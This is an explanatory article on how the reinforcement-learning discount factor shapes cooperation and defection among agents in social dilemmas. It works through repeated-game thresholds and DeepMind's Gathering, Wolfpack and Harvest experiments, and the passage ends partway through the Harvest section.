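# How the discount factor affects cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning social dilemmas

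## Discount factors, horizons and social dilemmas played over time

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Nearly every agent has a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and their interests can conflict. In a social dilemma, for example, each agent can gain by defecting, even though all of them gain if all cooperate.

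Cooperation often lowers an agent's immediate reward and raises its later reward, so the discount factor, γ, should affect whether agents cooperate. Agents trained to maximise only near-term reward might stop cooperating. In simple repeated games, game theory shows that self-interested players cannot sustain mutual cooperation when γ is below a threshold. The effect is less clear for agents that must learn their behaviour in richer environments, partly because "horizon" has several meanings in this literature.

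### The discounted return and Q-learning

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. Its rule for choosing is its policy. Training aims at a policy with a high expected discounted return, the sum

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

in which a reward *n* steps away carries the weight γⁿ. An agent with a γ near 0 is short-sighted and one with a γ near 1 is patient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a more prosaic reason for discounting: in a task with no end, a γ below 1 keeps the return finite and gives the standard algorithms their convergence guarantees. The γ in an experiment's settings may therefore be a technical default, and nobody need have thought about it as a level of patience.

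The discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the nominal horizon, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards carry substantial weight in the training objective. Another measure of the same decay is the number of steps until a reward loses a given share of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the general formula: all but a fraction ε of the total weight lies within log ε / log γ steps, rounded up.

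| γ | Nominal horizon (steps) | Steps to lose half the weight | Steps to lose 95% of it | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 29 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 0.90 |

The step from 0.9 to 0.99 looks small on paper and makes the horizon ten times longer.

Many of the experiments on this subject use Q-learning, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, describe among the standard methods. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. Mostly it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries a random one. After each action it sees a reward *r* and a new state *s′*, and it corrects the old estimate:

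$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate α scales the correction. The term in brackets is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and receives its only reward, 1, on the tenth action. On the first pass, only the value estimate for the tenth action changes. On the second, the estimate for the ninth changes too, because the action after it now has some value. Each further pass updates the estimate for one more action, back to the first. With γ at 0.9, the estimate for the first action settles at 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. In a corridor of a hundred steps, it would settle at about 0.00003, so small that any noise in the rewards would obscure it.

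The simplest way to train several agents is to let each one run this procedure on its own rewards and treat the others as part of the environment. Such agents are called independent learners. The convergence guarantees for Q-learning assume a stationary environment. That assumption fails here because, as Du and colleagues point out, each agent's improvement changes what all the others experience.

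### Four things that go by the name of horizon

The discount factor γ defines a nominal horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "effective horizon", as many writers do, but the term is more useful for the delay over which an agent has learned to link an action to its consequences, which can be much shorter. With a γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still carries weight, but the agent may never learn which of its actions caused it.

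Episode length, the number of steps before the environment resets, is separate from the horizon set by the discount factor. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used episodes of 1,000 steps with a default γ of 0.99, so each episode was ten times as long as the nominal horizon of 100 steps. At the first step, the last reward had a weight of about 0.00004, so doubling the episode length would hardly have changed what the agents were maximising. Language models, by contrast, can be trained without discounting. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on one such model, sets γ to 1 and gives the reward at the end of the model's answer, so the length of the answer is the only horizon.

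How the learner treats the end of an episode also matters. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that really end at a fixed time from tasks that the researcher cuts short for convenience. Rewards after the limit count only in the second kind, so there the update at the cut should include the estimated value of the state in which the episode stopped. With that correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Without it, the learner gives no value to anything after the cut, so in a social dilemma its objective leaves out any harm that would have followed.

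An agent that can observe how much time is left may also learn to exploit the end of an episode. In a toy problem from the same paper, jumping into a trap earns 1 immediately and then −1 on every later step, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the final step. Defecting in the last round of a game follows the same logic. If both players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, they can defect in it without being punished later, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

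A game with no known last round avoids this. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p* (the continuation probability). A reward *t* rounds ahead then arrives with probability *p*ᵗ, so in expectation it has the same weight as under a discount factor of *p*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses the same reasoning to derive geometric discounting from an agent's chance of survival. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) extends it to other distributions of episode length, where the weight on step *h* is the probability that the episode lasts at least *h* steps. A single γ matches these weights only if the risk of ending is constant and known. Fedus and colleagues, building on earlier work in economics, show that uncertainty about the risk can instead produce hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1+*kt*), which fits the measured choices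 of people and animals better than geometric discounting does.

When a game has both a continuation probability and a discount factor, the two multiply. If both are 0.9, they act like a single discount factor of 0.81, with a nominal horizon of about five rounds. They still affect learning somewhat differently. An agent with a γ of 0.9 in a long episode sees what happens fifty rounds later, even though it gives those rewards little weight. In a game that continues with probability 0.9, only about one play in two hundred lasts that long, so the agent has little experience of those later rounds to learn from.

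The last quantity is the number of steps a learner looks ahead in its updates. Basic Q-learning uses one observed reward and estimates everything after it. Other methods add up *n* observed rewards before using an estimate, and some use the full observed return. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), relying more on estimates increases bias but reduces random variation. The choice of *n* affects how quickly and reliably the agent learns about delayed consequences, but it does not change the agent's objective.

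These settings were far apart in OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2 at professional level. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that its γ was about 0.99984, a nominal horizon of 6,300 steps, or about 14 minutes of play. But training adjusted the network's memory over stretches of just 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Raising γ does not always make an agent plan further ahead, because γ also affects the learning process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that learning was less stable at the γ values that best covered a long task.

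### How much patience cooperation needs

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a social dilemma between two players. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each pair of payoffs below, the row player's is listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

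Repetition changes the calculation, because a player can now make its future moves depend on what the partner did. The harshest such rule is grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for ever. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the threshold for exactly these payoffs. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, a discounted total of 3/(1−γ). Defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

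$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3 \ge 5(1-\gamma) + \gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At a γ of 0.4, cooperation is worth 5.0 and defection 5.67. At 0.6, cooperation is worth more, 7.5 against 6.5, although the game's payoffs are the same. The threshold above which cooperation is worth more depends on those payoffs. It is (T−R)/(T−P), where T is the temptation payoff (5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3) and P the punishment for mutual defection (1); the sucker's payoff, S (0), does not affect it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies people and AI systems in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs give a threshold of 0.35, well below the γ of 0.8 it uses.

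Tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move, punishes a defection for only one round, so it needs a higher discount factor to sustain cooperation than a harsher punishment would. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, and play continues the same way afterwards in both cases. The defection therefore brings no gain when 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3. Below that value, the player does better by alternating between defection and cooperation indefinitely than by always cooperating. Garrido-Merchán's figures for γ = 0.6 are 7.5 for always cooperating, 6.5 for always defecting and 7.81 for alternating. At γ = 0.8, always cooperating gives 15 and alternating gives 13.9.

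These thresholds correspond to nominal horizons of two and three rounds. However, γ applies per step, and a round is a single step only in a matrix game like this one, so a value of γ is hard to interpret without knowing the game's time scale. Suppose that one exchange of provocation and reprisal in a video-game world takes 50 steps. For a reward one exchange later to keep at least half its weight, γ must be at least 0.986 per step, and for it to keep two thirds, γ must be at least 0.992. The common default of 0.99 meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

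### What can be stable and what agents learn

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are examples of a much more general result, the folk theorem. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and can observe one another's moves, nearly any feasible combination of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the game above that payoff is 1 per round, so the theorem covers mutual cooperation at 3 each, and also a lopsided outcome in which one player averages 4.3 and the other 1.01. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at every value of γ. The theorem therefore shows which outcomes can be stable, but not which of them a pair of learning agents will reach.

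In this theory, a high γ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Cooperation also requires memory. An agent whose policy ignores earlier rounds cannot punish defection, so two such agents can sustain only mutual defection, however patient they are. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported rate of cooperation depends on the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as on the learning algorithm. This is a fair criticism of any comparison of algorithms that does not report those settings.

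An equilibrium can also be unstable when agents learn. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. They proved that a pair of policies is stable under Q-learning if every action they prescribe is strictly best after every outcome the agents can observe, including outcomes that steady cooperation would never produce. Grim trigger meets this condition when γ exceeds *c*/*b*. Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise, meets it when γ exceeds *c*/(*b*−*c*).

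Tit-for-tat never meets this condition. If a patient player's tit-for-tat partner has just defected, the player does better by cooperating than by retaliating and starting a chain of alternating defections, so learning moves the policy towards unconditional cooperation. An impatient player's policy moves to unconditional defection. The 2/3 threshold above still holds for two players who never make mistakes, but Q-learners keep trying random actions, which lead them to situations where tit-for-tat is the wrong response. Random actions are also a problem for grim trigger, because a single defection ends cooperation permanently. In the simulations of Geng and colleagues, win-stay, lose-shift was the strategy that agents learned robustly.

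Whether win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against it gets 5, then 1 while both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Cooperating in those two rounds would have given 3 + 3γ instead of 5 + γ, which is not better for any γ below 1.

### When cooperation belongs to a whole policy

In a matrix game, a player cooperates or defects with a single move. Sharing a fishery takes thousands of small decisions, none of which counts as cooperation or defection on its own. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to cover such cases. It is a game played over many steps in which whole policies count as cooperating or defecting, and the payoffs to those policies form a social dilemma.

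To apply the definition, a researcher first needs a measure of behaviour. In one of their games, where agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, the measure was how often an agent fired. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative and policies above another as defecting; those in between are neither, since cooperativeness in such games comes in degrees. The researcher then plays the policies against each other in every combination, averages the rewards, and writes the results into a two-by-two table like the one above. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies four conditions:

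- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S: there is a motive to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating) or fear (defecting protects against a defector).

The results of this procedure depend heavily on how cooperation is measured. Beam use is a proxy, and an agent that rarely fires because it has never learned to aim looks as cooperative as one that has learned restraint. The discount factor also affects what counts as a dilemma, because the formal definition computes R, S, T and P as discounted returns. The same two policies can form a dilemma at a γ of 0.99 but not at 0.5. A discount sweep trains the same agents in the same game at several values of γ. If their behaviour changes across the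 sweep, they may be responding differently to the same dilemma, or the dilemma may no longer exist.

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a Schelling diagram instead. It plots the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. Greed is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when most others cooperate, and fear is present if they earn more when few others do. To produce cooperating and defecting policies, the researchers altered the environment during training. In Harvest, a game about a resource that regrows, they prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, a game about shared maintenance, they removed some agents' ability to clean. This method controls who counts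 as a cooperator more firmly than a threshold on behaviour does, but it shows only that the dilemma exists, not whether unconstrained agents would solve it.

Hughes and colleagues also defined intertemporal social dilemmas, the games in which γ should matter most. A sequential social dilemma is intertemporal if, for any sufficiently small number of steps *k*, an individual maximizes its reward over the next *k* steps by defecting. The harm to the group comes later.

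In such a game, an agent might gain 1 by taking an extra apple now but lose 2 some steps later. Restraint gives the higher discounted return only if the loss arrives before its weight has halved, which means within 68 steps at a γ of 0.99 and within 6 at 0.9. If five agents share a total loss of 10 equally, each still loses 2 and the result is the same. If the total loss is 4, each loses only 0.8, so the taker comes out ahead at any γ, while the group has a net loss of 3 before discounting. Raising γ can then make restraint worthwhile for an individual agent only if the others respond to the taking, as they do under grim trigger.

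The calculation also doesn't help an agent that hasn't learned that taking the apple caused the loss. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward is called temporal credit assignment, and Hughes and colleagues describe it as error-prone for both animals and algorithms. These errors are the main reason an effective horizon can be shorter than the nominal one.

A higher γ can also favour defection when defecting takes effort now and brings a reward later. In the 2017 experiments of Leibo and colleagues, agents with a higher γ defected more.

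## Gathering and Wolfpack: longer horizons led to more defection

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that longer horizons led to more defection in Gathering and Wolfpack, two small video games they used to introduce the sequential social dilemma. The discount comparison takes up only a few sentences of their paper, but it matters here because the theory of repeated games would suggest the opposite.

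### The rules, the agents and the measures

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. An apple gives a reward of 1 and disappears, and a new one appears after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice leaves the game for a fixed number of steps, called the time-out. The hit itself doesn't change either player's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

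In Wolfpack, two players are wolves and chase a third, the prey. A wolf that touches the prey while its partner is beyond a certain distance (the capture radius) gets the lone reward. If the partner is inside the radius, both get a higher team reward, on the reasoning that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Some agents learned to cooperate by meeting first and hunting together, and others by finding the prey and waiting beside it for the partner.

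Each agent learned independently using a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the agent's current view of the grid and estimates the value of each of eight actions: stepping in one of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. By default, the network had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained on random samples from the agent's last 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes. Agents chose all their actions at random at the start of training and one in ten at random by the end.

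In Gathering, the researchers measured defection as the number of shots divided by the time both players were in the game. In Wolfpack, they used two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which is 0 if the wolves share every capture and 1 if they share none. At the end of training in Gathering, one action in ten was random and one in eight of those fired the beam, so even an agent that never chose to fire would fire about once in 80 steps. *What counts as defection?*, an essay that proposes a formal definition, criticises the reliance on beam use. It suggests choosing a desired pattern of play without any firing, then using measured payoffs to test whether a given policy defects from it.

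The researchers first varied the games. In Gathering, agents trained for 40 million steps became aggressive when apples were scarce or the time-out was long, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful or the time-out was short. These differences appeared early, and any later changes in how often agents fired were nearly always increases. In Wolfpack, a larger team reward and a wider capture radius led to more shared captures.

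In the researchers' payoff tables, most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, with both greed and fear. An agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival. It also did better by firing at an aggressive rival than by leaving it alone, because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other and each gets some time with the apples. The Wolfpack versions varied more. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, and others had only greed or only fear. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which still defines sequential social dilemmas by the same inequalities, calls the greed-only games Chicken and the fear-only games Stag Hunt, their usual names.

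### Three changes to the agents

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the learners while keeping the same games. The idea came from a hypothesis in social psychology that people's concern for future consequences affects how they act in social dilemmas. They acknowledged that a Q-learner has no direct equivalent of this trait, but the discount factor is the obvious setting to try. They compared agents with different discount factors (γ) across a range of apple scarcity in Gathering and a range of team rewards in Wolfpack. They ran the same comparisons for the sizes of the experience store and the neural network.

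| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | More | More | For Gathering only |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less | For both games |
| Larger neural network | More | Less | For both games |

In both games, agents with a higher γ defected more readily. The exception was Gathering with very abundant apples, where even the most patient agents did not learn to attack. Apples there reappeared faster than one agent could collect them, so a rival did not reduce the number that the agent could collect.

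The larger store held a million steps instead of 100,000, which gave each agent more experience of the other's behaviour. The researchers' explanation for Gathering is that this experience helps an agent more with dodging the beam than with aiming it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

Network size had opposite effects in the two games, which the paper treats as its most interesting result. In Gathering, a larger network makes defection easier to learn, because hitting a moving rival twice is difficult, while collecting apples peacefully requires little attention to the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is the more difficult policy because a wolf has to coordinate with its partner, and a larger network makes that easier. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a short account for general readers, concluded that a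 greater capacity for complex strategies can produce more or less cooperation, depending on the game.

This result makes the discount comparison harder to interpret. An agent's rate of defection depends on what it would gain by defecting and on whether it can learn how to defect, and the discount factor γ can affect both.

### Tagging as an investment

According to the paper, firing at a rival in Gathering brings no immediate reward but lets an agent collect extra apples later, while the rival is away. An agent that discounts steeply gives those apples little weight, so it has less incentive to defect.

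The following example shows how large the effect can be. Its numbers are illustrative, although the time-out of 25 steps matches the version of Gathering in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026). Suppose that two agents share the apples equally and each collects half an apple per step on average. One of them stops collecting for 10 steps to chase and hit the other. For the next 25 steps it has the apples to itself and collects one per step. Then the rival returns, and both go back to half an apple per step. Compared with peaceful collecting, the attacker loses half an apple on each of the first 10 steps and gains half an apple on each of the next 25:

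$$\text{loss} = 0.5\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{9}) = 0.5\,\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

$$\text{gain} = 0.5\,(\gamma^{10}+\dots+\gamma^{34}) = 0.5\,\gamma^{10}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{25}}{1-\gamma}$$

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss while aiming | 3.26 | 4.78 | 5.00 |
| Gain while the rival is away | 1.62 | 10.05 | 12.50 |
| Net result of tagging | −1.64 | +5.27 | +7.50 |

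The attack is clearly worthwhile at a γ of 0.99, but at 0.9 the agent does better to keep picking apples. The two choices are equally good at a γ of about 0.945, a nominal horizon of about 18 steps. Being able to repeat the attack each time the rival returns increases the total gain or loss but doesn't change this threshold.

The attack leaves the pair worse off at every γ. Without discounting, the attacker gains 7.5 apples and the rival loses 12.5, a combined loss of 5, which are the apples the attacker failed to collect while aiming. The impatient agent refrains from attacking, though not out of concern for the group, and the pair would be better off if the patient agent refrained too.

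The same calculation reproduces the exception for abundant apples. The gain from an attack depends on how many more apples the attacker collects once the rival has gone, and in the example it collects twice as many. For the attack to be worthwhile, it would have to collect at least 48 per cent more at a γ of 0.99, and more than three times as many at 0.9. When apples reappear faster than an agent can pick them, removing the rival doesn't increase the number it collects, so the attack is a pure loss for any γ.

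A longer time-out also affects the two agents differently. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from attacking grows with each extra step the rival is away. At 0.9, attacking would reduce the agent's return even if the rival never came back, because the gain could not exceed 1.74 and the loss is 3.26. If the example is roughly right, lengthening the time-out should make patient agents much more aggressive but have little effect on short-sighted ones.

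Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on how quickly the agent can aim. With a time-out of 25 steps, attacking is worthwhile at a γ of 0.99 if aiming takes at most 19 steps, and at 0.9 if it takes at most 6. A short-sighted agent should therefore still fire when a rival is close and in line, which is consistent with a result in which aggression varies by degree. This also suggests that network size and γ interact, because an agent that has learned to aim quickly can benefit from attacking at a lower γ. The 2017 experiment varied the two settings separately, so it did not test this.

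In Gathering, attacking brings a loss first and a gain later, whereas in the intertemporal social dilemmas of Hughes and colleagues, defecting brings the most reward in the short run. In the example above, an attacker takes 20 steps to recover its losses, so an agent that cares only about the next few steps does best by picking apples, which counts as cooperating. This is enough to explain why patience increased defection in Gathering, when it is usually expected to increase cooperation. Attacking gave an individual agent more reward in the long run, so agents could defect more without being any worse at recognizing the long-term benefits of cooperation.

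### Why Wolfpack is harder to explain

The paper does not explain the discount effect in Wolfpack, and the investment argument does not apply there. A wolf that has reached the prey can take the lone reward at once or wait for its partner and get more. Waiting is the investment, so patience should favour cooperation.

One might object that a patient wolf also cares about all the later hunts that waiting would delay. This does not reverse the prediction. Take another illustrative case, in which each chase lasts 20 steps and the partner arrives 10 steps after the first wolf. With a lone reward of 1 and a team reward of *R*, waiting on every hunt is better when

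$$\frac{\gamma^{10}R}{1-\gamma^{30}} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{20}}.$$

The team reward must be more than 3.1 times the lone reward at a γ of 0.9, 1.6 times at 0.99, and 1.5 times with almost no discounting. The required reward falls as γ rises, however long the chase and the wait are. If the wolves had learned the best response to a partner who reliably turns up, those with a higher γ would have waited more often.

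So the explanation probably lies in how the wolves learned or how the researchers measured cooperation. Two explanations seem plausible, but neither has direct evidence.

The measure may partly explain this result, because it is an average per capture. A short-sighted wolf far from the prey has little reason to chase it, since the distant reward adds little to its value estimates. It may catch prey mainly when the chase brings the wolves together. A patient wolf can learn to head for the prey from anywhere, and will often arrive alone. Suppose short-sighted wolves make 10 captures in an episode and share 6 of them, while patient wolves make 20 and share 9. The patient wolves share more captures, but their defection score is higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.40. Counts of lone and shared captures would show whether this happened.

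The other possible explanation is the difficulty of learning to wait for a partner. Waiting is worthwhile only if the partner comes, and the partner is still learning and sometimes acts at random. Raising γ makes each value estimate depend on more of this unpredictable future behavior, so the advantage of waiting may be hard to detect. Hunting alone is a simpler policy and would be less affected. This explanation fits the finding that larger networks, which can learn more complicated policies, produced more cooperation in Wolfpack.

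Attacking is the more difficult policy in Gathering, however, so harder learning alone should have made patient agents attack less, but they attacked more. The incentive to attack would have had to outweigh the effect of difficulty. The same result in the two games may therefore have different causes, which makes it weaker support for a general rule than a result with one shared cause.

### Patience without retaliation

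The 2017 result is consistent with the theory of repeated games, in which patience supports cooperation only if defectors can expect punishment. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) points out that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best choice at any discount factor against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects.

The agents in Gathering were poorly equipped to punish aggression. Leibo and colleagues defined a policy as a rule that maps the agent's current observation to an action, with no memory of earlier observations. An agent returning from a time-out could fire at the other player, but it could not tell whether that player had fired or been peaceful, except through clues still visible on the screen, such as the player facing towards it. Two aggressive agents did tag each other in turn, which left both worse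 off. But an agent that fires regardless of how its rival behaves gives the rival no reason to stop firing.

Agents with memory might behave differently, because a rival could retaliate when it returns. In the example, the attack has a net value of 5.27 at a γ of 0.99. Suppose that the returning rival spends 10 steps hitting back, during which the first agent still collects its usual half apple per step, and that the first agent then misses 25 steps of collecting. That loss begins 45 steps after the original decision and has a discounted value of 7.07, so the attack would be unprofitable. At a γ of 0.9, the discounted loss would be only 0.04. A higher γ would therefore strengthen both the incentive to attack and the deterrent effect of retaliation, and the outcome would depend on whether agents had learned that retaliation follows attacks.

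*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that explicitly plan several moves ahead in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using an internal model of their partner. In a simplified setting where that model was static, deeper planning lowered cooperation. When the model predicted that the partner would strongly reciprocate, deeper planning could raise cooperation substantially. Planning depth and γ are different settings, but raising either makes later consequences count for more, and the effect on cooperation depends on what the agent expects those consequences to be.

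The result also depends on the number of players. With two players, removing the rival leaves one agent with all the apples. In a larger group, only the attacker spends time aiming, but everyone who remains shares the benefit. If the players divide a fixed supply of apples equally, removing one of three raises each survivor's share by 50 per cent, just above the 48 per cent that the illustrative attack needs at a γ of 0.99. Removing one of four raises it by 33 per cent, which is too little to make the attack worthwhile even without discounting. On these assumptions, the link between patience and aggression would disappear in a group of four.

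Agents in crowded games can still attack each other, particularly when an attack takes little time away from eating. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for training very large numbers of agents, includes its own game called gathering, in which agents can eat food or kill one another to monopolise it. After training, the agents rushed for the food first and tried to kill each other when two came close. An attack at close range takes little time, so this behaviour is at least consistent with the calculations above.

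### Later versions and a related test

Researchers still use Gathering, but no one appears to have run a later discount sweep in either game. The game called "Gathering" in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) has the same beam and a time-out of 25 steps, but its apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. Agents can therefore ruin the supply by overharvesting, which is impossible in the 2017 version because apples return on a fixed timer. A discount effect in the 2021 game would not count as a replication of the 2017 result.

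The closest thing to a later test used a game related to Wolfpack. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents in a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Agents that reach the stag together get 25 each. An agent that reaches it alone gets −1, and an agent that reaches a plant gets 2. The episode ends when both agents have received a reward. The agents were again independent learners, but they used proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

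In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, the agents learned to collect plants almost exclusively, for a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. To check whether poor settings caused this, the researchers searched over several settings at once, including γ values of 0.98, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. They then trained agents with the best settings for 12,000 rounds of updates, twelve times as many as before, but the agents still collected plants.

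This was a search for good settings, not a discount sweep, so it cannot isolate the effect of γ. The range of values was also unlikely to matter in so small a world. Even at the lowest value, 0.98, a shared stag 100 steps away is worth 3.3 after discounting, more than a plant reached immediately. Every agent in the search was therefore patient enough to prefer the stag if it could rely on its partner to cooperate.

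The agents lacked a way to discover joint hunting. When Yasir and colleagues first trained them with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step, they learned to hunt, and they kept hunting part of the time after the reward for plants was restored. The researchers also trained a single policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward, which removes the conflict of interest. It did about as badly in the same three versions, so the failure to cooperate in those versions was a learning problem that neither a higher discount factor nor a shared reward solved.

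## Harvest: sharing a resource that regrows

In Gathering, apples return on a fixed timer, regardless of how many the players take. In Harvest, which DeepMind researchers also introduced in 2017, an apple is more likely to regrow when other apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Overharvesting therefore brings apples at once and a loss later. The attack in Gathering brought a loss first and apples later, so a higher discount factor (γ) encouraged defection there but should favour cooperation in Harvest.

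That prediction is most reliable when one agent has the apples to itself. When several agents share them, an agent that leaves some apples gets only part of the benefit, and it may get none if another agent eats them.

### The value of the last apple

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the chance that an apple regrows on an empty spot depends on the number of apples within two squares of it. The last two columns of the table below show how much the next apple on that spot is worth now, if the number nearby doesn't change. With a regrowth chance of *p* per step, this value is *p*γ/(1−(1−*p*)γ).

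| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait (steps) | Value now at γ = 0.99 | Value now at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The most important decision is whether to eat the last apple in a patch. Suppose there are ten empty spots around it. If the apple stays, a new one grows about every ten steps, and picking only the new ones has a discounted value of 0.1γ/(1−γ), which is 9.9 apples at γ = 0.99 and 0.9 apples at γ = 0.9. Eating the last apple is worth 1. A patient agent should therefore leave it, but a short-sighted one should eat it even if no other agent will ever visit the patch.

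If five agents share the new apples equally, each agent's share of the income is worth 1.98 at a γ of 0.99, still more than the apple. But this assumes that no other agent eats the apple. If another agent eats it with probability *q* in each step, the income continues with probability 1−*q*, which multiplies γ like a continuation probability. Restraint stops being worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 1 per cent. Even for an agent that doesn't discount, the limit is only about 2 per cent.

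Learning agents can easily exceed these limits. Perolat and colleagues' agents acted at random as often as the agents in Gathering, so a rival standing next to the last apple would step onto it by accident about once in 80 steps, a risk of 1.25 per cent per step.

Measured payoffs show that the game is a dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that a two-player version has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means not attacking and sometimes waiting for apples to regrow. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language models played a related game and were told to act either for the group or for themselves. Those told to act for themselves earned more, no matter how many of the others cooperated.

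### Twelve learners and a time-out beam

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve independent deep Q-learners with the same small networks as in Gathering and a default γ of 0.99. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The beam worked much as it did in Gathering, with a time-out of 25 steps.

An agent trained alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. For the group, the researchers needed more than each agent's return, because agents can get better at collecting apples while the group collects fewer. They used four measures:

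- Efficiency is the total number of apples the group collects per step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so it equals 1 if all agents collect the same number.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady harvesting gives about 500 in a 1,000-step episode, and early depletion gives less.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in a time-out.

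Training went through three phases. The first, which the researchers call naivety, lasted about 900 episodes. During it, the agents learned to find apples and to stop firing, since firing gained them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful because the agents were still poor at collecting them.

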